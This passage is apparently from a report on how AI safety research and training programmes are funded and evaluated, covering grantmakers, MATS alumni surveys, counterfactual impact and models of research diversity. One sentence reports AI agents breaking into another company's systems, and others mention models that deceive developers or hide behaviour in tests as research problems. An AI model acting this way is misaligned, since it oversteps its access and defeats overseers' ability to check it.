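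A funder can also give someone, called a regrantor, a budget for making grants immediately. If the regrantor gives a project $10,000 and evaluators in the next funding round also decide to support it, the first $10,000 from that round refills the regrantor's budget instead of going to the project. Regrantors can therefore keep making grants if the evaluators later support their choices, but otherwise run out of money. This encourages them to consider what the evaluators will like, even though nobody has to approve their decisions in advance.

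Lightcone Commons aims to announce grants every three months, two months after each deadline. Someone who missed the 23 August 2026 deadline by a day would wait until about 23 January 2027 for an answer, and funders then have two months to pay.

The table compares these funds with the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which supports research on AI security and safety. The institute's *Grants* gives the fund's terms.

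| Source | Size of grant | Open to individuals | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF main round | About $390,000 on average in 2025 | Only with a fiscal sponsor | 6–8 months for a round |
| SFF speculation grant | Mostly $10,000–$500,000 in 2025 | Only with a fiscal sponsor | Usually paid within a month of approval |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed size | Yes | 2–5 months |
| Manifund | About $26,000 on average in 2025 | Yes | Days at the fastest |
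| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | Yes | No target yet |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | No, universities and non-profits only | About 8–10 weeks |

### Governments and companies

The UK AI Security Institute also led a much larger scheme, the Alignment Project. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, a success rate of about 7%. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and came from a £27 million pool.

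The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* asked for a short first application, which assessors judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with an expert's help. The timetable allowed about ten weeks from the first deadline to a decision. Like the Challenge Fund, the scheme normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their progress. A recent graduate with rent to pay may find it harder than a university to wait for the money. Most newcomers would benefit only if a professor or non-profit that won a grant hired them.

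The British government announced a second funding round for summer 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Some of the money in this government scheme came from AI companies. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also supported it. Companies had earlier set up their own fund, the AI Safety Fund, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the organisation managing the fund announced its own closure in June 2025. The Forum, an industry body, took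 over the fund and will spend what remains on narrowly defined projects.

Companies spend far more per person on their own fellowships. Anthropic spends roughly $125,000 on four months of stipend and compute for each fellow, three times LTFF's average grant. Companies often give outsiders services instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, which is useful to someone who already has a salary. *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, from the non-profit Foresight Institute, offered grants as well as compute and office space in San Francisco and Berlin to people who applied by 31 October 2026.

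### New money from AI wealth

The bulletin's estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for about half of the increase. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and might reach $350 million in 2026. The bulletin calculated the 2026 figure by doubling Longview's growth in the first half of the year, so it could be very inaccurate. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, planned to increase its giving from about $30 million to $100 million.

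The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025. In 2026 the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba joined to lead its work on what it calls AI resilience, and he announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Model safety is only one of the programme's four areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation wants to pay for independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, all of which could create jobs. Paul Christiano joined its board in September.

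Staff at AI companies may soon give much more. Parikh writes that funders are already working out how to spend billions of dollars from them. Nobody seems to have published how much Anthropic or OpenAI staff have given to AI safety so far. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That estimate covers every cause, not just AI safety, and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

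More money won't necessarily mean more training places. Like Kidd, the managers of the Transformative AI Fund think the field needs help starting new organisations more than it needs further courses and fellowships.

### How concentrated the money is

On the bulletin's figures, Coefficient's share of the listed funding will fall from about 72% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026, even though its spending will more than double. The 2026 share depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million, which may include a lot of biosecurity and cybersecurity work. Without the Foundation, Coefficient's share would be about 65%.

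These shares are rough. Some money is counted twice, such as when one fund gives to another. The list also leaves out government grants, companies' spending on their own safety staff and fellows, and Coefficient's private grants for 2025. Including company spending would reduce Coefficient's share of the whole field's funding, but a non-profit that can't get company money would still have the same funders to choose from.

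Readers can also infer little from the shares about any particular training programme. MATS, ARENA and BlueDot don't seem to publish budgets that show how much each funder pays, so outsiders can only make partial estimates. SFF's $289,000 for MATS would cover stipends for about 19 of the 120 fellows MATS planned for in summer 2026, with nothing left for housing, compute, staff or extensions. Other donors must pay for nearly all of MATS. By contrast, AI Safety Camp costs at most $300,000 a year, so SFF's $200,000 would cover at least two-thirds of a year if the camp raised the matching donations.

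Funding is also more concentrated than the number of funds suggests, because some donors give through more than one. Habryka expected about $24 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, of which Tallinn would give $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million. Tallinn already supports the field through SFF, and Moskovitz through Coefficient. SFF and Lightcone Commons also share evaluators. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz assessed applications for SFF in 2025 and agreed to do the same for Lightcone Commons.

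### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Over a few days in November 2022, the field lost one of its largest donors, the FTX Future Fund. The fund had launched that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly up to $1 billion, to AI safety and other causes in its first year. By September it had committed about $160 million, some of it through regrantors, who could make quick grants to individuals.

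FTX ran out of money in early November. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Individuals had the least protection. Someone who had left a job in October because the fund had promised to pay for a year of independent research would have no income and no employer, while a large charity could draw on its reserves or cut a project. People who had already received money worried that they might have to return it, because creditors can try to recover payments that a company made before it went bankrupt. Effective Ventures, a charity that then housed both LTFF and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to repay about $27 million.

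Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants. It also raised its standard for new grants in these areas because more people were competing for its money. The field therefore got through the loss of FTX as a large donor by depending more on Open Philanthropy.

Having more donors would help less if they all lost money at once. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, and AI company staff hold much of their wealth in their employers' shares. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, though each had already made a fortune elsewhere. A crash in AI share prices could therefore shrink several funders' budgets in the same year. It might also lead AI companies to cut their own fellowships when newcomers needed an alternative to donor funding.

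Stan also sees a problem for independence. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If more of the funding for such work comes from wealth made in AI, the people who check AI companies will depend on those companies doing well.

### Few expert funders or many

Supporters of large, specialised funders argue that judging AI safety work takes knowledge that most donors lack. Coefficient's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have seen how they turned out. Grantees also tell the staff things they wouldn't say in public. The grantmaker who wrote the post about Coefficient's need for grantmakers said in the comments that private information sometimes made them doubt organisations that SFF had supported.

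A fund also saves work. If 50 donors each assess the same 200 applicants, they make 10,000 assessments, whereas a fund can assess each applicant once. Donors acting alone tend to hear about well-known organisations with publicity staff, which need the help least. A fund that reads every application is more likely to help a newcomer with a small project.

Large funders can run short of staff before they run short of money. A grantmaker at Coefficient wrote that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF found this hard to believe, and named five organisations, including MATS, that they said could each use another $10 million. The commenter asked why Coefficient couldn't move millions of dollars after a month or two of work if SFF's temporary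 evaluators could.

The grantmaker gave several reasons. Some organisations want money from other donors because it is scarcer than Coefficient's and makes them less dependent on Coefficient. Others could use more money, but not as well as Coefficient's other grantees. Some are waiting because nobody has had time to review them. Most of the new staff's time would go into planning and finding founders, which takes much longer than answering applications. This explains the shortage of staff but also supports the case for more funders, since another donor could fund the organisations waiting for Coefficient's review.

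Grantmaking is itself a way into the field. A grantmaker named four colleagues whom Coefficient had hired during or soon after their studies. All four directed large sums within 18 months, and a commenter pointed out that all had been to Harvard or Oxford. Some newcomers therefore decide which other newcomers receive money, and those making the decisions may have had a fairly similar education.

Parikh doubts that full-time grantmakers make the best judges, because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical research and so may miss good ideas that nobody respects yet. LTFF relied mainly on people who did such work and assessed grants part-time. They know the field better but are also more likely to know the applicants. A reader of Parikh's announcement expected many grants to go to evaluators' friends and former colleagues, and thought this acceptable only if everyone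 acknowledged it.

Having more funders gives both good and harmful projects more chances to get money. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects a good project 60% of the time and wrongly accepts a harmful one 5% of the time. With one funder, the good project has a 40% chance of funding. With five funders who judge independently, its chance rises to about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), while the harmful project's chance rises from 5% to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Lightcone Commons accepts this risk and gives funders no way to block each other's grants.

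Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage a bad grant can do. If a newcomer spends six months on a useless experiment, the funder loses perhaps $40,000. Helping to start an organisation that speeds up dangerous AI could do far more harm. One commenter said that Coefficient's own grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, so expertise doesn't rule out that kind of mistake. The case for several independent funders is strong for small grants to individuals. But the calculation assumes that the funders judge independently, and an applicant gets only one chance if five funders defer to the same evaluator.

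## How much difference the programmes make

By 2026 donors had put at least $70 million into AI safety training programmes, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. The value of that spending depends on the programmes' counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Suppose a fellow starts a safety job in September but would have started the same job the following March without the fellowship. The fellowship has added six months of work and perhaps some skill, but not a whole career.

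Programmes usually publish fellows' satisfaction scores and alumni job placement rates. A placement rate would count the fellow who started six months early as a complete success.

### Where alumni work

When it advertised its ninth cohort in 2025, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security. It also reported that 10% had co-founded organisations in the field that were still active, though the two groups may overlap. A MATS advert for summer 2026 repeats both figures for alumni in general.

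Other fellowships report similar results. LASR Labs reports a rate of 90%, and the Talos Fellowship, a European policy programme, reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni). Thomas-Walters found the LASR figure only in recruitment posts and the Talos figure only in an appeal for donations. Pivotal lists employers of its 129 alumni, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, but doesn't say how many work in the field.

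A programme that accepts one applicant in twenty could report an 80% placement rate even if it taught its participants nothing. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, and 200 of the applicants would be working in AI safety two years later whether or not they took part. If the programme accepts 80 of those 200 and 20 other people, then does nothing for any of them, 80% of its alumni will still work in AI safety. Choosing this well wouldn't take extraordinary judgement, because the research experience and references that get people into fellowships also get them jobs.

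MATS is now about that selective, but many of the alumni counted in its 80% figure got in when it was easier. So selection probably explains less of their success than it will for the 2026 cohorts. The placement rate could also rise over the next few years just because MATS has more applicants to choose from.

The evidence about founders is a little better, because some of them have said what they think would have happened without the programmes. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Jesse Hoogland estimated that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

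However, more than one programme can claim the same organisation. PRISM Eval appears among the achievements of both MATS and Pivotal alumni, and former AI Safety Camp participants named Apollo as a project they had worked on with people from the camp. These claims may all be true, since an organisation can depend on more than one programme, but a donor who added up the programmes' lists would count some organisations twice.

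### What alumni said in 2024

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) responded. MATS is one of only two programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit to publish a response rate. Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment work, including 29% who were researching independently, so only about half of respondents had a job or internship in the field.

The survey's 46% response rate makes its result very uncertain. If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, about 85 others didn't reply. The true share of alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those 85 did, to about 90%, if all of them did. People with good news are probably more likely to answer. In the comments on the survey, MATS said it was also looking up where every former fellow worked, which would avoid this problem.

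The survey's question about counterfactual impact produced a second figure of 78%, the share who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This can't be a share of all respondents, because only 68% had published alignment research, so it presumably refers to those who answered the question about publications.

MATS combined the answers "possibly" and "probably", which mean very different things. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the paper depended on MATS could reasonably have chosen "possibly". Even a definite answer would be limited evidence of how much difference MATS made. A paper written during the fellowship on a mentor's idea depended on the fellowship, but its author might otherwise have spent those months writing a different paper. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which people can write without joining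 a programme.

Fewer alumni reported large improvements. 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

Thirty percent of respondents said they would have come to MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important result in the survey, because people that determined are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. But they may also have been willing to come unpaid because they expected MATS to help them a great deal. Their answer shows that they didn't come for the money, but not what they would have done if MATS hadn't existed.

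### Skills, references and contacts

MATS ran another alumni survey in late 2025 and got 123 responses. The results come from an unsigned, apparently internal analysis, which is also the source of much of the data on how MATS chooses fellows. The survey was opt-in, and according to the analysis, successful alumni who had stayed in touch were more likely to respond.

Alumni named these benefits most often:

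| Benefit | Times named |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skill is the most common single answer, although the commentary below these figures concludes that connections and résumés dominate and skill comes behind them. That conclusion holds only if the answers about résumés and connections are added together. They total 54, but may come from fewer than 54 people, because some respondents seem to have named more than one benefit.

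Skill also ranked highest in the 2024 survey. Among alumni whose job applications had got past the first round, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise.

The distinction matters because a skill makes someone better at research, whereas a line on a résumé mainly helps them beat other applicants. But credentials can also help the field. A mentor's reference adds a researcher if it persuades a cautious employer to fill a post that would have stayed empty. Neither survey included a question for employers about how often this happens.

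### The cost of an added researcher

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A fellowship takes 100 fellows at $50,000 each, for a total of $5 million. Afterwards 80 of them work in AI safety, but 50 of those would have done so anyway.

| People counted | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who entered the field | 80 | $62,500 |
| Fellows who would not have entered otherwise | 30 | About $167,000 |
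| The same, without 10 who took posts that equally good people would have filled | 20 | $250,000 |

The last row is the hardest to fill in for a real programme. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 audited programmes had published anything on what employers would have done without its alumni.

The result depends mostly on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. If that number were 20 instead of 50, each added researcher would cost about $83,000, without adjusting for posts that others would have filled. If it were 70, each would cost $500,000. Even a donor who knew the exact budget and placement rate could therefore misjudge the cost per added researcher by a factor of six.

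Ryan Kidd objects that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. In the example, if the 50 fellows who would have entered the field anyway each start six months sooner, the field gains 25 years of work. The 30 added researchers would supply far more, 300 years over ten-year careers. But if only the next two years matter, because dangerous AI systems will arrive by then, those 30 would supply only 60 years of work, and the 25 years gained from earlier starts would be a large part of the benefit.

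Kidd's argument is therefore strongest for people who expect such systems soon. But MATS hasn't published how much sooner its fellows find jobs, and the survey's figures on speed are about publications. Kidd also argues that the best applicants would presumably take a full-time safety job if they were offered one, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious. That suggests fellows had no better offer when they accepted, but some might have received one a few months later.

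Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024), commissioned by the camp's organisers, examined the careers of 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 48 had published work on AI or AI safety, and 21 had published for the first time after the camp, not counting anything based on their camp project. The assessment then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, because they might have moved into safety anyway, which left eight.

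Arb Research concluded that 5 to 10% of the camp's participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 is narrower because it pairs the $60,000 budget with the 5% rate and the $300,000 budget with the 10% rate, which is reasonable only if a better-funded camp produces more researchers.

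This estimate is more careful than a placement rate, but it has no comparison group, and some of the eight would probably have published without the camp. The assessment also doesn't measure how good their research was. Arb Research disclosed that its directors are former participants, which is a conflict of interest, although the main investigator worked independently of them.

Donors also can't conclude from these figures that the camp is better value than MATS. The camp is part-time and reaches people earlier, and some of them go on to MATS, which then pays for much of their training.

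### People who were rejected or left

Data on what rejected applicants did next is the most useful missing evidence, because it would show what people like the fellows do without the fellowship. Chris Clay, who collected more than 600 profiles of former fellows, called the share who would have entered the field anyway "The Golden Egg" and asked others to investigate it. Thomas-Walters found nobody who had investigated it.

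Many people keep trying, including yeedrag, who got into other programmes. A quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Kidd has written that many of the people MATS rejects are very capable researchers or engineers who can't find anything better, and that some of them have experience in AI safety.

The interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety* included 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. People who gave up don't reapply or volunteer for such interviews, so all these sources miss them and can't be used to calculate a success rate for rejected applicants.

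A few alumni in the 2024 survey had drifted away from the field or had doubts. One was a postdoc working on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would make a difference. A third said the programme had made them feel they didn't belong in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement.

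Fellows also complained about what they had given up to take part. A former machine learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another fellow would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better, but would still count as a success in a placement rate.

In the survey, one alumnus out of 72 (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it after finding that it included people from later cohorts and people who replied late. Of the three alumni from the first four programmes who chose this category, two were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The third was at an incubator for companies meant to improve AI safety. A higher figure of 10% also circulates for MATS alumni.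 Staff on safety teams at AI companies mostly counted themselves as doing alignment work, so anyone who thinks those teams help the companies compete would want a separate figure for them.

### Comparing people near the cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed, a method called regression discontinuity design. A programme would take the scores it gave applicants in a past round, find the lowest score that earned a place, and look up what people on either side of that cutoff were doing 18 months after the decision. If those people were otherwise almost identical, the programme probably caused any sudden jump at the cutoff in the share working on AI safety.

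The method relies on selectors being unable to tell such people apart reliably, and the evidence suggests that they can't. Application data explained at most about a third of the variation in MATS mentors' later ratings. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again in retrospect. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point out of ten. The two who turned out best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

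Suppose 80% of the last 20 people admitted to a programme work in AI safety 18 months later, as do 65% of the first 20 rejected. The programme's estimated effect is 15 percentage points, far below its 80% placement rate. But this is a difference of three people, and the margin of error is about 27 points in either direction. With 200 people in each group, it would be about 9 points. A single cohort is therefore too small to measure an effect of this size, so programmes would have to combine their data or wait for several rounds.

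MATS would also have to decide which cutoff to use. In 2026, applicants' scores determined who reached the last stage, and mentors' rankings then determined who got offers. If only one in ten of the people just above the score cutoff became fellows, an effect of 15 percentage points on each fellow would raise the group's success rate by 1.5 points, too little to detect. People on the waiting list who never got a place would make a better comparison group, because mentors had wanted them too.

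Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship. If people who just miss MATS go to LASR or Astra and do as well as those who got in, MATS adds little beyond what those programmes offer, but fellowships as a whole might still make a big difference. Researchers would need to record whether each applicant got into any programme, which is another reason to combine the data.

Rejection itself can change what people do. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared early-career scientists who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The winners later won much more funding, partly because some of those who missed stopped applying. If rejection by a fellowship discourages people in the same way, this kind of comparison will make the fellowship look better than it is, because nobody would have been rejected if the programme didn't exist.

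A further objection is that the best fellows matter most. Someone who helps run ML4Good, another AI safety training programme, wrote that a cohort of 15 exists mostly for its top three people, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A test of applicants near the cut-off would never include them. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to those who barely got in. Both could be right, and the test can't settle the question. The test is more useful to a donor deciding whether to pay for 20 more places than to one deciding whether the programme should exist.

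None of the 17 programmes in the audit has published a comparison of this kind. MATS has some of the necessary data. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a record of papers and citations for fellows from five rounds, but it doesn't cover people MATS rejected. Another MATS analysis, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, looked at applicants who reached the last stage despite missing the required score. It compared how mentors ranked them, but not what they did later.

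Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. He thinks a well-informed funder may judge a programme better than an outside evaluator who doesn't know the field, because the real aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. This is a fair objection to treating job counts as the final measure of success. But it is easy to check whether someone works in AI safety, and private investigations don't help other donors or applicants.

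Kidd also argued against choosing fellows by lottery, which one reader had suggested as a stronger test, because mentors are unpaid and want to pick their own fellows, and because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters's version avoids the problem with mentors because it uses decisions that programmes have already made, but it would need applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using their data. Programmes should publish their definition of success before looking at the results. Otherwise they could run the comparison privately and release it only if it made them look good.

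In response to the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application, and it aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

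## How recruitment could narrow the range of ideas

Some critics think that the way AI safety recruits and funds people steers newcomers towards a few approaches, so the field could miss something important. Even a perfect count of the researchers a programme adds would not show this, because ten people who join one project count the same as ten who join different projects.

### What diversity of ideas means

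The diversity of ideas in a field is how much its research problems, methods and background assumptions vary. In AI safety, the problems include how to detect a model that deceives its developers and how to stop one company from gaining too much power. One researcher might study deception by examining a network's internal parts, and another by observing the model in situations designed to expose deception. Background assumptions are beliefs that researchers rely on without testing, such as that dangerous AI will resemble today's language models, or that companies will adopt a safety method once somebody shows that it works.

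Fellows can come from varied backgrounds and still have similar ideas. Twelve fellows from twelve countries might all look for deception in language models, using the same interpretability method and holding the same expectations about future AI. Degrees in twelve different subjects wouldn't broaden their ideas unless they used what they had learned to work differently.

Six men of the same age from one mathematics department could have very diverse ideas about AI safety. One might want a proof that an AI system is safe, another might trust only experiments, a third might think the real problem is political, and the rest might disagree with all of them. They may still share assumptions that none of them has noticed, because none has had the kind of life or training that would prompt an objection. Recruiting different kinds of people can therefore widen the range of ideas, but counting nationalities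 or degrees can't show whether it has.

### Why a field might spread its researchers out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who can look for a molecule's structure either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them. But only guessing would have worked, so they never find the structure. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the community would have done better if a few had tried the method they all thought less likely to work.

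An invented example shows why. A field has 100 researchers and two approaches, A and B, which succeed or fail independently of each other.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.664 |

With the split, both approaches fail with probability 0.42 × 0.80 = 0.336, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.664. Losing 20 people hardly lowers A's chance of success, because A already had nearly all the people it could use. The split is worthwhile as long as 20 people give B more than about a 5% chance of success.

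The benefit of splitting people between A and B depends heavily on the two being independent. If both rest on the same false assumption, both will fail. In the extreme case, where B can work only if A does, the split gives a 0.58 chance of success, slightly worse than putting everyone on A. So a field with many methods but one set of background assumptions may be less protected against failure than it looks.

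Kitcher's own model makes a different simplifying assumption, that at most one method will succeed. In one version, a method with *n* researchers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. A community of *N* researchers should divide itself between two methods whenever

ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) < *kN*

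and should then put (*kN* + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂))/2*k* of them on the better one. With *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.2 and *k* = 0.05, a field of 100 should put about 61 people on the better method and 39 on the other. A field of 20 should put everybody on the better method.

### Why each newcomer may still choose A

A newcomer who wants to work on the approach most likely to succeed will choose A, which has a 0.58 chance of success, compared with 0.20 for B. Kitcher thought that ambition might correct this. Suppose one person on the successful approach wins a prize, and everyone on it has an equal chance. Each of the 80 people on A then has about a 0.7% chance of winning (0.58/80), while each of the 20 on B has a 1% chance (0.20/20). People who want the prize will move to B even though they think A is more likely to succeed.

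A newcomer to AI safety usually needs a mentor, a stipend and something to show after three months, and then a job. If most mentors and employers work on one approach, all of these are easier to get there. A less common approach might offer a slightly better chance of fame in ten years, but newcomers need an income before then.

Ambition can also fail if B needs a critical mass of people before it has any real chance. If it needs 15, the first person to leave A gives up a 0.6% chance of the prize for almost none. Kitcher's remedy is for people to move together, as when the head of a laboratory changes direction and the students follow. This seems to happen in AI safety. Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, according to Transformer. A funder could do something similar by paying several people to start on a neglected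 approach at once.

### Disagreement that lasts long enough

In Kitcher's model, researchers already know how promising each method is. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when they have to find out. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes his model, in which each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods seems better and revises their opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. Sometimes the better method gives poor results by chance. If everyone in the community talks to everyone else, those results can persuade them all to drop it, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would show their mistake.

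Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method. In his 2010 paper, he concluded more broadly that a community benefits from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives properly. Scientists who are slow to change their minds can also sustain this disagreement.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with different numbers and found that communicating less helped only when there were few researchers, little data and a small difference between the methods. Zollman had given the two methods almost equal success rates, 50% and 50.1%. When the better method's rate rose to 51%, the less connected community's advantage shrank to about two percentage points, and at 53% it disappeared. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that telling scientists to communicate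 less is bad advice, but that transient diversity is valuable across models.

In other modelling work, too, diversity helps only in some conditions. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found a benefit only when the problems were hard enough. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one available. If that carries over to real research, newcomers could be useful by picking a good approach that isn't the current favourite, without having to pick one they think is hopeless.

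All these models simplify heavily. Kitcher admits that real scientists have only a rough idea of each method's chances of success. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised Kitcher's model. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes an alternative in which researchers explore a landscape of approaches without knowing beforehand where the good ones are.

Kitcher's assumption that everyone will recognise a correct answer is a more serious problem for AI safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something terrible, even though it might hide its behaviour during tests. A field that tries five approaches instead of one is more likely to find a solution, but also more likely to accept one that doesn't work. The models give a reason to want some spread of approaches,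 but they can't show how much AI safety needs.

### How mentors might pass on their ideas

Some argue that recruitment narrows the field's range of ideas through a cycle. In this account, newcomers take their research problems from mentors, who work on a small number of agendas. Programmes select people who already fit those agendas. Funders with similar assumptions pay for the work, and readers who share them judge it. Some of the newcomers become mentors, and the cycle repeats.

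*How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), by the alignment company Conjecture, argues that mentoring can narrow the range of ideas in conceptual research, which tries to work out what the alignment problem is and how anyone might solve it. It says that almost every attempt to train conceptual researchers relied on mentoring by existing ones. Newcomers therefore absorbed their mentors' "ontological commitments", or basic beliefs about what kind of problem alignment is, and found it hard to see the problem any other way.

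MATS answered a similar criticism in 2023, in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. It said it tells fellows to "download but don't defer", or learn how a mentor thinks without simply accepting it. Fellows spend far more time with each other than with their mentors, and MATS mixes people from different streams in its housing and discussion groups. Several fellows had switched mentors when their interests changed, which shows that fellows can depart from a mentor's agenda, but not how often they do. Learning from a mentor stops newcomers from repeating old mistakes, so ideas in a field without mentors might be more varied but worse.

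In 2022 Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month programme for five people that aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas. Instead of specialist mentors, it used a generalist who would criticise any idea without promoting an agenda of their own. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scores the programme at zero out of five by that aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. Replacing the specialist mentors was not enough to produce new agendas here, though five people are too few to prove much, and the organiser thought that better selection and teaching would have helped.

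Even if every fellow copies their mentor exactly, the mix of approaches narrows only if some approaches grow faster than others. Suppose 80 mentors work on approach A and 20 on approach B, nobody leaves, and each mentor trains one fellow a year. Half of A's fellows become mentors, but only a quarter of B's do, because B offers fewer jobs. After five years, A has about 608 mentors and B has about 61. B's share has fallen from 20% to 9%, although it has three times as many mentors as before.

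Programmes can counter this narrowing by choosing mentors with varied approaches, as MATS says it does. But they can choose only among people who already have a research agenda and are willing to mentor, so an approach that nobody has started working on won't get a mentoring stream.

### Who applies and who gets in

When MATS scores applicants, it gives less credit for research experience that is further from its streams. In 2023, its advertising reached mostly people who already knew the field, through word of mouth, AI safety chat groups, job boards and the forums of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Most of its fellows came from AI safety or effective altruism.

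MATS feared training people who would go on to make AI more capable, so it deliberately sought applicants motivated by catastrophic risk, required them to know the basic arguments, and paid much less than its typical fellow could earn as an intern in industry. This filter narrows the field's background assumptions, since people who doubt the risk are less likely to apply or get in. It doesn't necessarily narrow the field's methods, because people who fear the same catastrophe can still disagree about how to prevent it.

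None of Refine's five participants was British or American, yet its organiser found the applicants alike in many ways. Refine had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, and the organiser thought this would never attract a linguist or a sociologist. Even PIBBSS, which recruits from other sciences, had trouble reaching social scientists.

A reader of Transformer's essay on the field's insularity replied that this criticism is a few years out of date. The reader argued that programmes recruited mainly from the rationalist and effective altruist communities when most interested people were there, but now look outside them. BlueDot, for example, advertises on LinkedIn. MATS had also begun to advertise more widely by summer 2023, on Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. Wider advertising changes who applies, but it has less effect on who gets in if the selection criteria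 stay the same.

### Funders and readers

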